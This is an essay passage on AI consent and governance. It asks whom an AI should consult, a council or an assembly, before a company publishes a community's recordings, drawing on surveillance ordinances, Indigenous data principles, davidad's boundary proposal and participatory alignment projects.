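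A protocol for the daughter's tapes could include separate questions about copying and publishing for each song. The elders might release the harvest songs, keep the initiation songs private, and let initiated members abroad listen with a password. An AI that only counted yes and no answers would miss this arrangement, which could satisfy most of the people involved.

But the AI still has to decide whom to ask, and a company that wants approval will suggest people who are likely to give it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines 22 documents about public-sector AI and surveillance in three American places. One was Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county wrote that community engagement had been a priority and mentioned six meetings about the project. The "external stakeholders" at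 these meetings were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, and no document shows the families taking part.

Pandey and Saxena relied on documents instead of interviews, so some families may have attended without being recorded. Still, the case shows how easily an institution can consult professionals and call them the community. The company could do the same with folklorists, a tourist board and a heritage charity.

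Oakland, California, has a stronger rule. Its city council may approve new surveillance technology only after considering the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. The council may still overrule the commission. The commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commission had requested. The elders would be similarly ill-equipped to give advice if the company sent them a 200-page contract and a two-week deadline.

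Detroit's ordinance has an exception for "exigent circumstances" but lets the police define them. An AI protocol would probably need some exception for emergencies, since a surgeon sometimes can't wait for an unconscious patient to wake up and consent. But if the company could decide what counts as an emergency, it could count the decay of the tapes as one.

Asking can also change the group. If the AI always approaches the council, the council gains power over people who never chose it, and the assembly loses its influence. A protocol is less likely to entrench either body if permissions expire and members can replace their representatives. Someone then has to decide which members may replace them, which again requires deciding where the group's boundary lies.

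### What Indigenous data principles require

If the community is an Indigenous people, a growing set of data principles applies to the company's request. The best known are the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) explains that under a Canadian set, OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), Indigenous communities must own and hold data about their peoples as well as decide who may use it.

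These principles conflict with the legal rule's answer. EMRIP defines Indigenous data as information in any format that is about Indigenous peoples, comes from them or may affect them, so the tapes qualify no matter who owns the copyright. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) describes CARE as adding collective consent where other data principles rely on individual consent, so the daughter's signature would not be enough.

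In a July 2026 statement, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact called on AI companies to prevent the use and sale of cultural expressions without collective consent. It also asked for free, prior and informed consent to the development of AI. Under that standard, a people decides without pressure, before the work begins and with the relevant facts. EMRIP studied the standard in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018).

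Some of this is becoming practical. In November 2025 the engineering body IEEE published its *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data*, a common way to record how data relate to Indigenous peoples. According to GIDA's *IEEE Provenance*, the practice covers historical collections, so an archive could apply it to tapes from the 1970s. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* describes labels that attach a community's authority, protocols and permissions to a file and stay with it. An AI agent that opened recordings labelled this way could see that the initiation songs were restricted, even if the company hadn't mentioned it.

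A people may also object after its data has been taken. *IKTRACE* reports that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which forbids unauthorised data mining, once demanded that the holders of AI repositories delete improperly extracted data.

The principles give authority to the people as a whole, but they don't specify whether its council or its assembly exercises that authority. If each writes its own label for the same song, the AI still faces the dispute. It could look for a register of members and ask everyone on it, but registers carry risks. EMRIP notes that Norway doesn't sort its statistics by ethnicity, partly because of past misuse, and that information about the Sami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, is outside Sami control. An AI that could respect only peoples with a complete list of members would pressure other peoples to create one.

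### Agreeing on a list beforehand

Davidad wanted people involved earlier, helping to draw up the AI's inventory of the world. The inventory would be looser than a fixed list, because people could keep revising it. If people had settled the inventory before the company's request arrived, the AI wouldn't have to choose between the council and the assembly.

How the AI would use such a list also matters. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* reproduces a 2022 tweet in which davidad imagined a "night watchman", a powerful AI that guarantees its citizens a baseline of security and does nothing more. Leaving aside a part about access to natural resources, its goal is to maximise

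U = the minimum, over all citizens, of −(violation of that citizen's boundary)

so an outcome is only as good as it is for the citizen who suffers the worst violation. No weights come into it.

Suppose that publishing the tapes violates the valley community to degree 1, while preventing the daughter from publishing them violates her to degree 0.4. If both are citizens, publishing scores −1 and preventing it scores −0.4, so the watchman stops her. If only individuals can be citizens, and publication crosses no individual's boundary, publishing scores 0 and the watchman lets her go ahead. The outcome depends on whether a community can be a citizen. In his tweet, Davidad said that citizens might include humans and AIs, but he didn't mention groups.

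The people who draft the list therefore make the political choice, long before most of those affected know that it concerns them. Groups would have good reason to lobby for a place on it, and once listed, a group could control decisions by making its own injury look the worst. If nobody revised the list, a council that everyone had abandoned would still be protected, and an assembly that the emigrants founded a year after the drafters finished would have no standing.

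In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a way to keep such decisions open in the written principles that developers use to train a national AI model, with Denmark as the example. They would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision has a main text and one or more minority texts of equal standing, and an underdetermined one leaves the matter to whoever applies it.

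A disagreement counts as contested only if it survives informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and belongs to a constituency rather than to scattered individuals. The dispute over the recordings seems to qualify. But somebody has to decide that the elders are a constituency and that, for example, five cousins who object are not.

Beltoft and colleagues suggest that a model facing a contested provision could present several positions, follow the main text unless a minority text suits the setting better, or hand the decision to a person. Presenting several positions works well if someone asks the AI what the community thinks about sharing its songs. It doesn't work for the company's request, because the AI can't both publish a song and keep it private.

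The researchers also simulated attempts to corrupt the process. In each run, 1,000 citizens proposed and challenged provisions, and a committee of 50 voted on them. Half the committee were developers, and the rest were citizens chosen at random. A run succeeded if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless. When corrupt citizens proposed harmful provisions, at least 95% of runs still succeeded with 55% of the citizens corrupt. When they instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, which is close to inventing groups, the same share of runs succeeded with up to 80% corrupt. But the false claims filled the queue, so only 40% of harmless proposals got through on average across all levels of corruption, compared with 67% under the other attack.

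Much of this robustness comes from assuming that every developer is honest. A harmful proposal needs 25 votes. Corrupt members support it 95% of the time, and honest members support it by mistake 15% of the time. If all the citizens are corrupt, an evenly split committee gives it on average

25 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.15 = 27.5 votes

and it usually passes. If developers hold 38 seats, it gets only about 17. Beltoft and colleagues accordingly found that giving developers three quarters of the seats almost removed the danger, and they acknowledge that this reduces citizens' real power. In the valley's case, it would mean that engineers outvoted the community on who may hear its initiation songs.

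The simulation also labels every provision as harmful or harmless from the start. The council and the assembly have no such label, because they disagree about whether publication is harmful.

### How AI projects choose their communities

AI developers already collect preferences and rules from the public, and each project has had to decide whom to ask. Most start with where people live. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, to rank possible answers to sensitive questions. Participants had to be able to read English. OpenAI then compared their rankings with ones an AI model derived from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and found about 80% agreement.

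OpenAI's staff chose the questions, and the company decided through internal review which changes to the Model Spec to adopt. It acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with the participants. The process was a consultation and gave no one the power to refuse anything.

An earlier experiment gave the public more influence over the text. In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on principles that about a thousand Americans had proposed and voted on. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this is a kind of majority rule. If the valley's 3,300 members drew up principles for their recordings this way, the emigrants could outvote everyone else on every principle.

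Researchers recruited people for Meta's Community Alignment dataset by country rather than by community. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They found wide disagreement within every country, while the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences. They then hired 3,603 other people through a data-labelling platform to create the dataset. It keeps each person's choices separate, so later researchers can group people by attributes other than country, but only those the project recorded.

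The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, reaches a wider range of people with *Global Dialogues*, online discussions of 15 to 60 minutes about AI. Prolific, the company that finds the participants, recruits from each world region in proportion to its population. Where participants are hard to find, it takes whoever in the region signs up first. This is a sensible way to sample the world, but if each survey chose 1,000 people at random, only about one survey in 2,500 would include a member of the valley's community.

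Other projects let communities define themselves. *CommunityBench* (2026), a test of whether models can infer a community's norms, takes its communities mainly from Reddit, where users form their own groups. Anyone can join most of these groups with a click, so they provide little evidence about communities that people are born or initiated into.

*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) goes further and infers a community's norms from what its members accept, without asking them their preferences. The paper warns that the inferred norms reflect the people who remain and may encode the values of whoever holds power, especially where a community has weak safeguards against manipulation. In the valley, the method would learn the elders' rules from the people who still live by them and miss anyone who had emigrated because of those rules.

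*Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026) describes a queer speech project that counts anyone who identifies as queer as a member of the community, then considers who might be missing. If the project recruited only through Queer in AI, a network of researchers, most participants would be English speakers from richer countries, so the paper suggests contacting queer organisations elsewhere. The company with the tapes could also check who is missing, and might find that neither the council nor the assembly includes the valley's teenagers, who will soon have to decide whether to go through initiation.
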